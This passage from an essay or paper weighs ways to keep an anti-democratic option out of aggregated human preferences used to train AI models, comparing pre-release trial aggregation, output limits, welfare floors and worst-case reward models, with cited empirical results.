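The developer could also wait to exclude X until it is about to win. In a consultation held in several rounds, X might rise from 3 to 20 and then to 45 per cent. The organisers would have time to find out why, publish arguments against it and let people change their minds. In most cases X would presumably never come close to winning, so nobody would have to exclude it. This is close to Justice Brandeis's preference for answering bad speech with more speech.

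However, an aggregate can change without such a warning. In Chatbot Arena, two votes were enough to change which model ranked first. Training can also turn a small lead in the scores into a large difference in behaviour, and a new model may reach millions of people the day it is released. The harm may therefore begin before the danger looks imminent.

The policy therefore requires a gap between calculating the result and acting on it. A developer can create one by running a trial aggregation and checking the outcome before release. "Imminent" then means that X wins, or changes the winner, in the trial. The policy is reasonable for an advisory survey, or for a model that the developer can withdraw quickly. It is a poor choice if the developer plans to let people download the model, unless the trial covers the situations where they will use it.

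### Admitting every preference and limiting outputs

Unlike an input filter, which removes X before the count, an output limit restricts what the finished system may do. It keeps every preference, so the developer has a full record of what people want. It also applies when a harmful idea comes from another source, such as the model's initial training text or a user's request. In Kazeev and Phan's design, a model can always meet such limits by declining a request.

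The main objection is that excluded outcomes can still influence which permitted outcome wins. In the first L and M example, an output limit prevents X from winning, but X still affects the scores, so M wins. If an input filter removes X before the count, L wins instead. A developer who counts all preferences and prohibits only harmful outputs has therefore chosen M over L, perhaps without noticing.

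The limit also has to specify what it protects. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a welfare floor, under which the system maximises total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen level. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model answers. Standard training and two other methods left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare declined as the floor rose.

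This kind of floor gives a bad result when applied to X. If the only question is whether to adopt X, and nobody may do worse than they would under a coin toss, the system must adopt X exactly half the time. Adopting it less often would put its supporters below the floor, and adopting it more often would put everyone else there. With more questions to decide, the system could compensate the supporters elsewhere, but that amounts to the concessions they could extract with a veto. The method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor, and here those people are the three who want to disenfranchise their neighbours.

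Siththaranjan and colleagues tested another cautious method, which predicts a range of reactions to each answer and scores the answer by the worst of them. They used comparisons in which some annotators had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful behaviour, the standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 per cent of the time and was almost as accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66 per cent compared with 68. This approach could protect a minority from an answer that most people like, but it could also reject an answer that supports equal rights because a few people detest it.

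A developer who sets an output limit against anti-democratic options should therefore name the rights it protects and not rely on how unhappy people say they are. Such a limit is sensible for a general-purpose chatbot, where the developer can test it and most of the danger comes from what the model helps people do. For a system that manages an electoral register, even a small failure rate would be too high, so the developer should also remove X from the options before the count.
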